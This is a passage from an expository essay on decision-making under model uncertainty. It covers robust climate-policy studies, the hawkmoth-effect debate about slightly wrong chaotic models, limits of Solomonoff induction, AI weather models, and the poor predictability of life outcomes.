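With β = 1 the planner maximizes expected utility, and with β = 0 the planner considers only the worst 1% of futures, or about 27. The researchers averaged over this 1% instead of using the single worst future because their distributions for warming and damage include very high values with low probabilities. Taking more samples therefore keeps turning up a worse case, so a plan based only on the worst future would keep changing as more computing power allowed more samples.

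The expected-utility policy cuts emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100. The policy designed for the worst 1% of outcomes starts at just over 20% and reaches about 80% in 2100. On a scale where 0 and 100 are the worst and best outcomes without any cuts, moving from the first policy to the second raises the average for the worst 1% from the high 40s to above 60 and lowers expected utility from about 89 to about 86. Much of that fall comes from the last small improvement in the worst cases, so a planner who stops before that point gets most of the protection for a small part of the loss in expected utility.

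This is the loss if the planner's probabilities are right. McInerney and colleagues also calculated how each policy does for given amounts of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The expected-utility policy does best if the warming is small and worst if it is large. They warn that a policy can have high expected utility but do much worse if an estimate is slightly wrong. A policy with slightly lower expected utility that is less sensitive to such errors is then the better choice.

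Learning reduces the performance a planner gives up for robustness. In one test, the planner finds out in 2075 whether the Atlantic circulation is sensitive to warming. For a planner who maximizes expected utility, the news changes the policy very little. A planner who also wants to keep the average of the worst 1% of outcomes at 55 can still cut emissions faster if the circulation is sensitive and relax if it isn't. McInerney and colleagues value the news for that planner at about 20% of one year's world output, or roughly $12 trillion.

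Much of the reason for caution disappears once an irreversible change has happened. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes models in which a climate system can tip permanently into another state. The risk of tipping greatly raises the estimated harm from an extra tonne of carbon, because cutting emissions might prevent or delay the change. Once the system tips, that estimate drops immediately, even though the damage may take a long time to develop fully.

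### One emissions path for a hundred models

In the largest recent comparison, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues built 100 models from five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. They calculated the best emissions path for each model, ran every path in every model, and chose the path whose largest regret across the models was smallest.

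The robust path reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, while about 80% of the other candidates get there later. Peak warming on that path averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case.

The robust path is strict because emitting too much causes far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount causes about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. The largest regret from emitting too much is about fifteen times as high as the largest from emitting too little. The highest regrets come from models in which warming slows economic growth and the losses persist, rather than models in which warming reduces output only in the year it occurs. Planning for those high-regret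 models means spending more than necessary if the damage turns out to be mild.

These ratios explain the direction of the hedge but not how much it reduces expected welfare. Rennels and colleagues do not report that loss, so their study doesn't show how close the robust path comes to the optimum for any given set of probabilities.

They do compare it with the path that has the highest average welfare when all 100 models count equally. That path reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later. At first sight, this looks like a large difference between avoiding regret and maximizing expected welfare. But the study also picked the candidate with the lowest average regret, and it reaches zero in 2050 as well. This is odd, because the average regret of a path is

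average of the best welfare in each model − average welfare of the path.

The first term is the same for every path, so the path with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average welfare. They probably differ because the researchers searched freely for the equal-weights path but chose the low-regret paths from only 100 candidates. Each candidate was the best path for a single model, so none was designed as a compromise among models.

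Some of the thirty-year difference therefore probably comes from search error. A wider search might find a path with a lower maximum regret, and that path might reach zero earlier or later. The researchers kept the method simple to include many models, so more computing would help directly here. Their paths also never respond to new information, and the earlier result about learning in 2075 suggests that adaptive paths would make the hedge cheaper.

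### Whether the rival models are different enough

These measured losses in performance may be too low because the rival models resemble one another. In all five monetary models, people form expectations consistent with the model, prices adjust slowly, and monetary policy has no lasting effect on real output. A rule that works in all five could still fail in an economy where people expect next year's inflation to match last year's.

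The objection has some mathematical support. Suppose the planner can choose from a fixed set of strategies and has found the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Adding another plausible model can raise that regret but can't lower it. A study that leaves out a plausible model can therefore only underestimate this measure of the performance lost to robustness, while near-copies of models already included add almost no information about it.

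The small monetary model gives a rough idea of how much a less similar rival matters. Levin and colleagues found the best rule for each fitted model among those that respond to forecast inflation a year ahead and the current output gap, then tested these rules in the small model. For a bank that cared only about inflation, three of the four rules raised the bank's loss by about 190% to 220%, and the fourth produced multiple equilibria. For banks that also cared about output, the rules raised the loss by between 8% and 38%. The objection is therefore very serious for a bank that cares only about inflation but fairly mild for the others, even though the small model was the least like the rest.

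The 100 models in the climate study differ least in how they represent the cost of cutting emissions, which has the most effect on the cost of robustness. The robust path costs more in mild futures because it cuts emissions quickly. The models use two versions of the cost of those cuts, both from DICE. Several cost parameters vary, but the two versions differ in structure only in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon dioxide than the world emits. If rapid cuts cause political or industrial problems that DICE leaves out, the robust path could cost more than it does in any of the 100 models.

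Other omissions could make the robust path look better. The 100 models mostly leave out climate tipping points. Cai reports that including five tipping points, each able to make others more likely, raised the estimated harm from an extra tonne of carbon nearly eightfold. Adding such a model would increase the regret from cutting emissions slowly. But it might not make the robust path cut emissions much faster, because the study already limits how quickly they can fall.

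Adding models can also distort the analysis. With equal weights, an idea counts for more if researchers have published more versions of it. Only one of the five damage estimates in the study has lasting effects on growth, so equal weighting gives such effects a 20% probability. Adding four more versions of that estimate would raise the probability to more than half without any new evidence. Minimax regret avoids this problem, but a single implausible model can determine its result.

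When Rennels and colleagues extended the estimate with lasting growth effects to 2300, it projected that warming would make cold countries such as Mongolia, Iceland and Finland thousands of times richer than they would otherwise be. The researchers capped each country's gain at 500% of its output. The cap is sensible, but it reflects their judgment about how far to trust the model, and a different cap could change the regrets.

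## What unlimited computing achieves with a slightly wrong model

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) used a thought experiment to argue that a nearly perfect model may not produce nearly perfect forecasts, even with unlimited computing power. A planner using a single model that fits almost perfectly lacks the warning that comes from comparing 100 rival models, most of which must be wrong.

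### The Demon and his apprentices

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now called Laplace's Demon, that could calculate the entire future. It would need unlimited computing, the true equations of the world and exact observations of the world's present state. Frigg and colleagues imagined two apprentices to the Demon who lack some of these.

| | Unlimited computing | True equations | Exact observations |
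|---|---|---|---|
| Demon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senior Apprentice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freshman Apprentice | Yes | No | No |

In a chaotic system, the Senior can't predict exactly what will happen, because small errors in her observations grow. She therefore starts from a spread of possible present states and runs each one through the true equations. This gives her a probability for every future state, and nobody could get better probabilities from the same observations. A planner with her forecasts could find the strategy that is optimal for the true probabilities.

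The Freshman does the same with equations that are slightly wrong. He assumes that if his equations are close enough to the truth, his probabilities will be close enough to be useful. He is like a superintelligence with vast computing power and an imperfect model, except that he cannot improve his equations.

### The fish pond

The Demon tests both apprentices on a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let *r* be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman uses a well-known equation called the logistic map:

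next week's *r* = 4*r*(1 − *r*).

The true equation, which the Demon and the Senior know, is

next week's *r* = (1 − ε) × 4*r*(1 − *r*) + ε × (16/5) × *r*(1 − 2*r*² + *r*³),

where ε is a small number, set to 0.1. With that value, the equation simplifies to

next week's *r* = [3.92 + 0.32*r*(1 − *r*)] × *r*(1 − *r*).

The real pond therefore behaves like a logistic map whose coefficient varies from close to 3.92, when the pond is nearly empty or nearly full, to 4, when it is half full. The Freshman's coefficient is always 4.

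His forecast for the next week is never wrong by more than 0.005. The largest error occurs when the pond is about 85% full, where he predicts 0.500 and the true figure is 0.495. Even the best fixed coefficient, about 3.986, reduces the largest error only to about 0.0034, so the model's error is structural.

Frigg and colleagues picked a true starting state at random and generated 1,024 starting points consistent with it. They ran these points through both equations and sorted the results into 32 equal bins. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well at weeks 2 and 4. By week 8 they hardly overlapped, and the Freshman gave a very low probability to what actually happened.

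The failure happens this quickly because small errors in this pond roughly double every week. An error of 0.005 in week 1 grows to 0.04 by week 4, slightly more than the width of one bin. By week 8 it is 0.64, or most of the range.

An unlucky starting point could have caused the result, so Frigg and colleagues repeated the simulation with 2,048 random ones. They measured the difference between the two forecasts by their relative entropy:

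sum over bins of (Freshman's probability) × ln(Freshman's probability / Senior's probability).

The measure is zero if the forecasts match, and it could reach about 10.4 in these tests. The original pair scored 8.23 at week 8. In the repeat runs, the Freshman's forecast agreed with the Senior's in about a quarter of cases, and almost half of the pairs scored 7 or more. The measure ignores how far apart the bins are, so a narrow forecast that misses by one bin can score as badly as one that misses by twenty. A planner who needs only a rough figure might therefore do better than these scores suggest.

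Exact observations don't make the Freshman's predictions reliable either. When he ran the Demon's true starting state through his own equation, his prediction soon bore no relation to the real pond.

### Uninformative and misleading forecasts

If the simulation runs longer, the two forecasts start to look alike again. By weeks 16 and 32, both have spread out towards the pond's long-run frequencies, which are how often it is in each state over many years. Such forecasts are uninformative because they no longer depend on the pond's state today. Frigg and colleagues distinguish them from the Freshman's forecast at week 8, which is misleading because it gives high probability to the wrong states.

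The difference matters to anyone who acts on the forecast. Suppose a fish dealer must decide eight weeks ahead whether to book a refrigerated truck. The truck costs 10 and saves 100 if the pond is more than 90% full that week, which happens in about a fifth of weeks. Assume the Senior's forecast correctly identifies those weeks. The Freshman predicts a full pond just as often, but he is right only as often as chance, except where his forecast matches hers.

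| Dealer's rule | Average gain per week |
|---|---|
| Book when the Senior predicts a full pond | 18 |
| Book every week | 10 |
| Book when the Freshman predicts a full pond, if a quarter of his forecasts match the Senior's | 6 |
| Book when the Freshman predicts a full pond, if none do | 2 |

A dealer who ignores the Freshman and books every week does better than one who trusts him, but still falls 8 short of the optimum for the true probabilities. Running the wrong equation more times won't recover any of that 8.

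Frigg and colleagues also showed that a forecast that looks accurate can still lose money for the person relying on it. Their Freshman opens a casino where gamblers bet on which bin the pond will be in four weeks later, when his forecast still resembles the Senior's. He sets the payout at 1 divided by his probability. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each, and every round each bets a tenth of their money on bins whose probabilities, by his forecast, fall within a certain range. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least ten times their starting money. The researchers then gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game from 2,048 starting points. Most casinos went bust within a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40.

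The gamblers know nothing that the Freshman doesn't, but they win because he sometimes gives a very low probability to something fairly likely. If he puts 1% on a bin with a true chance of 5%, he pays £100 for a winning £1 bet, so the gamblers get back £5 on average for each £1 they stake. The Freshman's business is unusually fragile, however, because it accepts bets with no margin for error and would only break even on average even if his probabilities were correct.

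The Freshman can save the casino by treating no event as less likely than some minimum. Only two gamblers still win with a minimum of 5%, one with 10%, and none with 20%. The drawback, as with other robust strategies, is lost performance: at a minimum of 20% he never pays more than £5 for a £1 bet, so some gamblers may go elsewhere. His forecasting model also can't show him which minimum is high enough. The researchers found which one was by running the casino against the true pond.

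### How general the problem is

One artificial pond doesn't prove much about other systems. Frigg and colleagues tried to generalize the result using a property called structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its equations changes its paths only slightly. Mathematicians have proved that structural stability is typical of smooth systems on two-dimensional surfaces, but such systems can't be chaotic. In 1966 Stephen Smale showed that it isn't typical in a broader class of systems. Frigg and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a nonlinear model to make quantitative predictions should first have to argue that the model is structurally stable. They acknowledged that they had only a plausibility argument and knew of no rigorous proof.

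The hawkmoth effect is the damage that a small structural error in a model does to its forecasts. Erica Thompson coined the name in 2013 by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a small change to the starting state has large consequences later.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, replied that the mathematics doesn't support the analogy. Structural stability is a guarantee about every sufficiently similar equation, so a single exception breaks it, even if nearly all the others give nearly the same results. The property also concerns the shape of a system's paths, not the size of forecasting errors. The solar system isn't structurally stable, they note, yet astronomers predict it very well.

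They also argued that the pond is a poor example. The standard definition covers only equations that can run backwards, and the logistic map can't, since 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. They proved that mixing a small enough amount of any bounded function into a model keeps the largest one-step error as small as you like. In their view, a small one-step error therefore doesn't show that two models are really alike.

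Their last objection is weaker for this pond because the two equations also have similar slopes, which differ by at most 0.08 while the slopes themselves go up to 4. The reply contains an algebraic slip. It puts the largest difference between the equations at *r* = 0.5, where they agree exactly, although the size it gives for that difference is right.

It matters more whether errors in real models behave like the Freshman's, and Nabergall and colleagues say that they mostly don't. Climate scientists and meteorologists find that small changes to a model usually have little effect on its climate statistics or forecasts. Nabergall and colleagues' main example is adjusting parameters, which doesn't change the form of the equations, but modellers report the same for many kinds of structural change.

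Nabergall and colleagues concede several exceptions. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, one weather centre very accurately forecast that it would hit New York, while another centre's slightly different model predicted that it would head out to sea. Climate models also disagree about the Atlantic circulation. They conclude that researchers have to examine the evidence for each model and each use.

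*An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017), an earlier version of their reply, went further and argued that a small error in a model is likely to produce only a small error in its probabilities. That claim is too strong for detailed forecasts of a chaotic system. A model error of 0.005 has much the same effect as misreading the state of the pond by 0.005 every week, and ordinary chaos makes both kinds of error grow. This objection doesn't depend on any theorem about structural stability.

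The same reasoning limits what Frigg and colleagues can claim. A slightly wrong model is still valuable for a while, and improving it extends that time. If errors double every week, halving the model's error makes the forecast useful for about one more week. This fits the history of weather forecasting, where much of the progress has come from better models, as Nabergall and colleagues point out.

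In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith rejected the criticisms and restated their claim for structurally unstable models. On the evidence so far, Nabergall and colleagues have the better case about how to judge models in general, since nobody has shown that most small errors are as harmful as the Freshman's. But the pond example shows that unlimited computing can't guarantee good probabilities when the equations are slightly wrong.

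### When long-run frequencies are enough

The dealer who books a truck every week needs only a rough long-run frequency, as does the engineer choosing the height of a flood wall. The Freshman's equation puts the pond above 90% in about 20% of weeks, and the true equation gives nearly the same figure. Booking every week pays as long as the real figure is above 10%, so the dealer would not lose money even if the 20% estimate were twice the true figure. A strategy like this still works despite a structural error if the error leaves the relevant frequency on the same side of the break-even point.

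Nabergall and colleagues argued in 2017 that climate projections estimate how averages will change under different levels of emissions and don't try to trace the weather forward from its present state. The Freshman's failure at week 8 is therefore weak evidence against such projections.

But a small error in the model can make long-run frequencies wrong. If the logistic map's coefficient is 3.8, the pond varies irregularly between about 18% and 95% full. If the coefficient is 3.83, the pond settles into a cycle of about 16%, 50% and 96%. From the same starting level, the two equations' predictions for the next week never differ by more than 0.75 percentage points. Yet a business that makes money only when the pond is between 60% and 90% full would do so regularly in the first pond and never in the second once it had settled.

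The frequencies can also change over time, as Frigg and colleagues note of the climate. The amount of detail a planner asks for matters too. Frigg and colleagues were particularly doubtful about British climate projections published in 2009, which gave results on a 5-kilometre grid and included figures such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. A strategy that depends on such a figure needs a much more accurate model than one that depends only on the country getting warmer.

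### Errors that every model shares

The Freshman relies entirely on one equation, which exploratory modeling is meant to avoid. He could instead run thousands of logistic maps, each with a different fixed coefficient, but none would match the true pond, because its coefficient changes with the number of fish.

He would do better with an ensemble that lets the coefficient take any value between 3.92 and 4 each week. The true coefficient always lies in that range, so if his starting points include the true one, one of the paths will match the pond exactly, even though he has never seen the quartic equation. But the forecast is vaguer. Choosing a coefficient from this range can change the next week's figure by up to 0.02, and such differences also double, so within about six weeks the paths cover most of the range of possible figures. Because the forecast is now uninformative rather than misleading,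 the fish dealer can see that it is no use for week 8 and book every week instead.

An ensemble doesn't even need to contain the true equations to support a good strategy. Suppose at least one future in the set gives every strategy a payoff within η of what it would really earn. The chosen strategy may then earn up to η less than in that future, and the best alternative may earn up to η more, so

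actual regret ≤ largest regret in the set + 2η.

The modular plant from the earlier example has a largest regret of 6. If one of the modelled futures gets every payoff right to within η = 2, the company's actual regret can't exceed 10. More searching may find a plant with a smaller largest regret, but it doesn't change η, which depends on how well the models describe the world. A model can predict the market's path badly and still have a small η if the payoffs depend on something it gets right.

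The guarantee fails if every model makes the same large mistake. Suppose all the company's models assume that the supplier will keep making modules. If the supplier goes out of business after the first modules arrive and demand turns out to be high, the modular plant earns 58 instead of 94. The large plant would have earned 100, so the regret is 42 instead of 6. Running more simulations with those models would not help, because none of them would include the supplier's closure.

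Averaging the models' forecasts doesn't remove an error they all share. If 100 models each have an independent error of about 10, averaging reduces that part of the error to about 1. If they also share an error of 10, the average is still wrong by about 10.

Rival models are most useful when they disagree. A New York official who looked at both sets of forecasts for Hurricane Sandy would have seen a serious chance of a direct hit, which was enough to justify preparing if it cost little compared with the damage. There was no such warning of the ozone hole over Antarctica, which formed because of chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds. Nabergall and colleagues note that a model without those reactions could not have produced the hole from any starting conditions.

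Frigg and colleagues argue that including every possible model and weighting each by its probability isn't a workable remedy, because nobody knows how to define the set of all possible models, and there may be no natural way to assign probabilities over it. Any sample of models that planners draw may also miss the true one. Exploratory modeling doesn't need probabilities, but planners must still choose which models to include.

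Robust Decision Making keeps every future that existing knowledge doesn't rule out. A theorem in *Structural Chaos* (Mayo-Wilson, 2015) makes this principle hard to apply to chaotic systems. Suppose the true equation is continuous and chaotic, and a planner keeps every model that the available data and instruments can't distinguish from it. Then, for any part of the system's range and any sufficiently distant date, at least one of those models puts the system there on that date, even if they all start from the same state. The planner would therefore have to prepare for every part of that range. The theorem doesn't show that such models are likely, and some of them behave strangely, with sudden jumps at isolated points.

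Planners therefore have to exclude some models on grounds other than the data, such as physical theory or simplicity, and may exclude the wrong ones. The Freshman's ensemble includes the true pond if he lets his coefficient vary between 3.92 and 4, but not if he is more confident and allows only 3.99 to 4. He can't find out which range is wide enough by running more simulations with either one.

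## Whether computation can make up for missing data

The Freshman might find the right range for his coefficient by looking at old fish counts. If somebody had counted the fish every week to within a tenth of a percentage point, one pair of weeks near the level where his equation is least accurate would show that it is wrong, and a longer record could help him find a better one. The thought experiment doesn't allow him to improve his equation, but real planners can improve theirs, so part of their model uncertainty may remain only because nobody has done the analysis yet.

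### Three kinds of uncertainty

Better inference from data the planner already has would remove some uncertainty. Removing more would require new observations. The rest is randomness, which nothing available before the event can remove.

Take the company that can't decide between two market models, one with a 90% chance of high demand and one with a 50% chance. Suppose its archive holds reports on twenty comparable markets that nobody has analysed, and demand turned out to be high in 18 of them. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the company's beliefs:

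odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under model A / probability of the data under model B).

Here the ratio is (0.9^18 × 0.1^2)/0.5^20, or about 1,570. A company that started at even odds should now be almost certain of the 90% model, although it has made no new observations. It still doesn't know whether its own market will be among the 10% with low demand.

If the archive contains nothing relevant to the choice, its contents are equally probable under both models. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds do not change however long the company computes.

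Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a simple example of missing data. In effect, someone flips a coin and hides it, and the planner has to say which side is up. The planner has data only from other coin flips, which have nothing to do with the hidden one. Even after a million of them, the planner has a 50% chance of being right, whereas one look at the hidden coin would give the answer. Machine learning researchers often define "epistemic" uncertainty as the kind that more data removes, but Young argues that it matters where the data come from.

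The difference can be very large. Suppose each look at the coin shows the wrong side 10% of the time. By Young's formulas, ten looks remove at least 98% of the uncertainty that looking can remove, while observing more of the unrelated flips removes none of it. If only one in 10,000 of the planner's observations happened to be a look at the coin, at least a quarter of that uncertainty would remain after 7,800 observations.

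Young also warns against treating agreement between models as knowledge. Neural networks trained on the same data can converge on the same answer even though none of them has any information about the hidden coin. In Young's experiments, their disagreement fell about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty did not change.

### Weighing every computable model

The strongest theoretical argument for computation is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It imagines a reasoner that considers every model a computer program can express. For a sequence of yes/no observations, the reasoner does the following:

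1. List every program that assigns probabilities to such sequences.
2. Give each program a starting weight of 2^−*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple models start ahead.
3. After each observation, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to what happened.
4. Predict the next observation with the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

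This reasoner's list would include the pond's true equation from the start, even if nobody had ever thought of it. That seems to answer the worry that planners will leave out the true model.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that such a reasoner learns quickly. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. Then, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states the theorem,

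expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*,

where the total covers every prediction the reasoner will ever make. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

The proof starts with the true program, which is on the list with a weight of 2^−*K*. The weighted average therefore gives any sequence at least 2^−*K* times the probability that the true process gives it, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the weighted average never exceeds *K* ln 2. On average, each prediction adds at least twice its squared error to that logarithm, so the expected sum of the squared errors is at most half of *K* ln 2.

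Because the total stays finite over endless predictions, the errors shrink towards zero. With a limit of 347, the reasoner should expect at most about 34,700 predictions that are off by 0.1 or more. The errors could still take a long time to shrink, since 34,700 predictions at one a day would take 95 years.

A smaller version runs on an ordinary computer. If the planner has a finite list of models, gives them equal starting weights and has the true one on the list, the limit is half the natural logarithm of the number of models. That is 2.3 for 100 models and 6.9 for a million. This supports the optimists' case, because a planner with more computing power can consider ten thousand times as many models, making it less likely that the true one is missing, while the limit on its error as it learns which one is right only about triples.

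### Limits of the guarantee

No computer can run the full version, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every process. Approximations eventually converge on the right length, but nobody can tell how close they are. There are also about 10^301 programs of up to 1,000 bits, far too many for any machine to try. A real superintelligence could consider only a tiny fraction of the programs, and the guarantee wouldn't hold if it skipped the true model.

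The theorem also assumes that some program describes the true process. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) studies what happens when only part of the data follows a computable pattern. For example, each bit in a sequence might appear twice, so that the second of each pair is predictable while the first can be anything. Earlier work showed that the reasoner eventually learns such patterns, but the general limit on its total squared error grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, which makes the limit useless for a pattern that takes 1,000 bits to describe. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give a much better, polynomial limit for some patterns that a program can compute within a fixed time.

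A program's length depends on the programming language, so the reasoner's starting beliefs do too. If translating from one language to another takes 5,000 bits, a process that needs 1,000 bits in the first language may need 6,000 in the second, which raises the limit from 347 to about 2,080. This difference stops mattering with endless data, but it may determine the forecast when there are only a few hundred observations. Somebody who wants to favor a particular model can design a language in which that model is the shortest. When the data can't separate two models, as with the hidden coin, only the starting weights can favor one over the other.

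The most serious problem for a planner is that a limit on total error doesn't protect against one irreversible mistake. In one model, the town's lake collapses if the town releases more than 6 units of pollution; in the other, the threshold is 10. If the town has never released more than 6, both models fit its records equally well. If the reasoner puts the chance of the lower threshold at 5% when it is really 20%, this adds only 0.0225 to the total squared error. But the town then releases 10, which earns 6 less on average than the robust choice, and it may not get another chance to learn.

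The limit is also an average over possible histories. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out that future losses are therefore small only for "most" sequences, and the planner's sequence might not be one of them.

### Forty years of weather

Weather forecasting is the best practical evidence that better inference can make up for missing data. An old way to forecast from records alone was to find a past day that resembled today and see what followed. By one estimate, this would take about 10^30 years of records. That requirement came mostly from the method. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures.

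Hassanzadeh and colleagues give several reasons why 40 years of data is enough. A neural network learns a smooth rule for how the weather changes over a few hours or a day, so it doesn't need to find a nearly identical day. It can also learn from similar events in other regions, which gives it many more examples.

They attribute much of the remaining success to the lack of detail in the training data. Errors in a real atmosphere grow fastest at small scales and then spread to larger ones. A model trained without the small scales can learn their average effect without picking up their rapid error growth. To test this, they trained AI models on a simple artificial system in which they controlled the data. When predicting the large-scale variables, models trained on every variable at every time step made errors about seven times as large as models trained on only the large-scale variables at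 longer intervals.

Pangu-Weather, an existing weather model, showed the same pattern. It comes in separate versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. When each version ran on its own, the 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days.

This success gives some support to the optimists' claim that much regularity is left to find, but it has limits. The 40 years of data come from a reanalysis, which combines observations with a physics-based weather model to fill in the whole atmosphere, so the AI models were trained on data that already contained some physics people had worked out. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also say these models forecast unprecedented extremes badly, and those are often the futures a robust planner worries about most. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues ran nine AI models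 for a simulated year. Such models do well for up to about 15 days, but on longer runs they often become unstable, drift away from realistic weather or stop reproducing the seasons.

### Thirty days of hindsight

Nabergall and colleagues point out that better models can still improve weather forecasts. Chaos should eventually stop the improvement, though, and the usual estimate of the limit for detailed forecasts is about two weeks.

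Vonich and Hakim challenged that estimate in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, until its forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

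Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method depends on knowing the outcome. But the result suggested that good enough observations might allow forecasts twice as far ahead as most researchers believed possible.

Their next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), made that reading less certain. It compared changing the starting conditions with changing the model itself, on 36 dates in 2017. Over ten days, changing the starting conditions cut GraphCast's total loss by 79%, changing the model cut it by 76%, and changing both cut it by 80%. So the fit to the record couldn't show whether the original error lay in the observations or in the model.

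They then used Pangu-Weather as a check, and kept a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. The next table gives the average reduction in error from the adjusted starting conditions alone.

| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 79% | 14% |
| With the check | 31% | 21% |

Much of the original improvement apparently came from starting conditions that made up for GraphCast's faults. The check doesn't prove that the remaining changes are right, because it could miss errors that both models share. Vonich and Hakim now write that they are less sure the 30-day result shows a longer limit to prediction, because some of it may come from overfitting.

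With enough adjustable parameters, a planner with huge computing power can find several explanations that fit the past very well, but it still needs independent evidence to tell which of them will work next month.

### Why life outcomes resist prediction

Forecasts of people's lives have improved much less. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes for American children and their families, including school grades, evictions and layoffs. (The team count comes from *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*.) To predict grades at age 15, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age nine, and could train their models on 2,121 children whose later grades they knew.

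*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry for grades scored only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is as good as guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. Because the scale uses squared errors, a score of 0.19 means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The organisers reported in 2020 that even the best entries did only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

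A low score can mean that the answer isn't in the data or that nobody managed to find it. Lundberg and colleagues separate these with a formula:

expected squared error = variation among children with identical records + squared error in estimating the average for such children.

They call the first term irreducible error and the second learning error. A better method, with more computing or more children to learn from, can reduce only the learning error, which may have been large here. Even if each of the 12,942 items had only two possible answers, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. With 2,121 examples, a method has to rely on many assumptions about which differences matter.

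To look for prediction error that no analysis of the data could remove, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best entry predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly. His death came after the last survey the teams could use, so no analysis of those surveys could have revealed it. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when her home life was difficult. The survey didn't ask about that kind of help, though it could have. But Lundberg and colleagues didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much overall.

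The best entry predicted an average grade of 3.15 for a boy called Charles, and he got 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother became concerned and banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. She could respond to what she saw without a six-year forecast, which is how an adaptive strategy works.

Later studies used more data and computing. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, describe a Dutch contest that used surveys and population registers to predict who would have a child. Accuracy was modest, and combining the best survey model with the best register model improved it only slightly. They think small samples are unlikely to be the main reason. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a rich survey and registers covering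 the full population.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) comes closest to directly testing the effect of more computation. The researchers trained millions of models, with thousands for each of hundreds of life outcomes. Most outcomes were still not very predictable, and the best methods predicted only slightly better than an extremely simple benchmark.

This is fairly strong evidence that trying more standard methods on such surveys won't help much. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because forecasting the weather from records also looked hopeless until someone tried a different method. But the weather is easier to forecast, because the same physical laws hold everywhere and the records show the state of the whole atmosphere every hour, whereas the Challenge left six years of each child's life unobserved. Lundberg and colleagues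 expect life outcomes to be more predictable over very short periods, or when a few facts sum up a person's situation, but think such cases are rare.

Planners can often manage without predicting individuals. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate group averages well even when people within each group vary a lot. A school district deciding how many tutors to hire needs to know roughly how many children will struggle, and it can find out which ones later.

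### AI forecasters and the best human forecasters

Many planning decisions depend on politics, economics and other world events. An AI system can read far more about these than any person, so if public information contains a lot that people have missed, AI forecasts should eventually become much better than human ones.

ForecastBench continually tests AI forecasters against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress, and it expected AI to catch up around November.

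It seems to have happened sooner. In July the institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often need judgment about one-off events. In the spring, the best AI's error on such questions had still been about 50% larger than the superforecasters', according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

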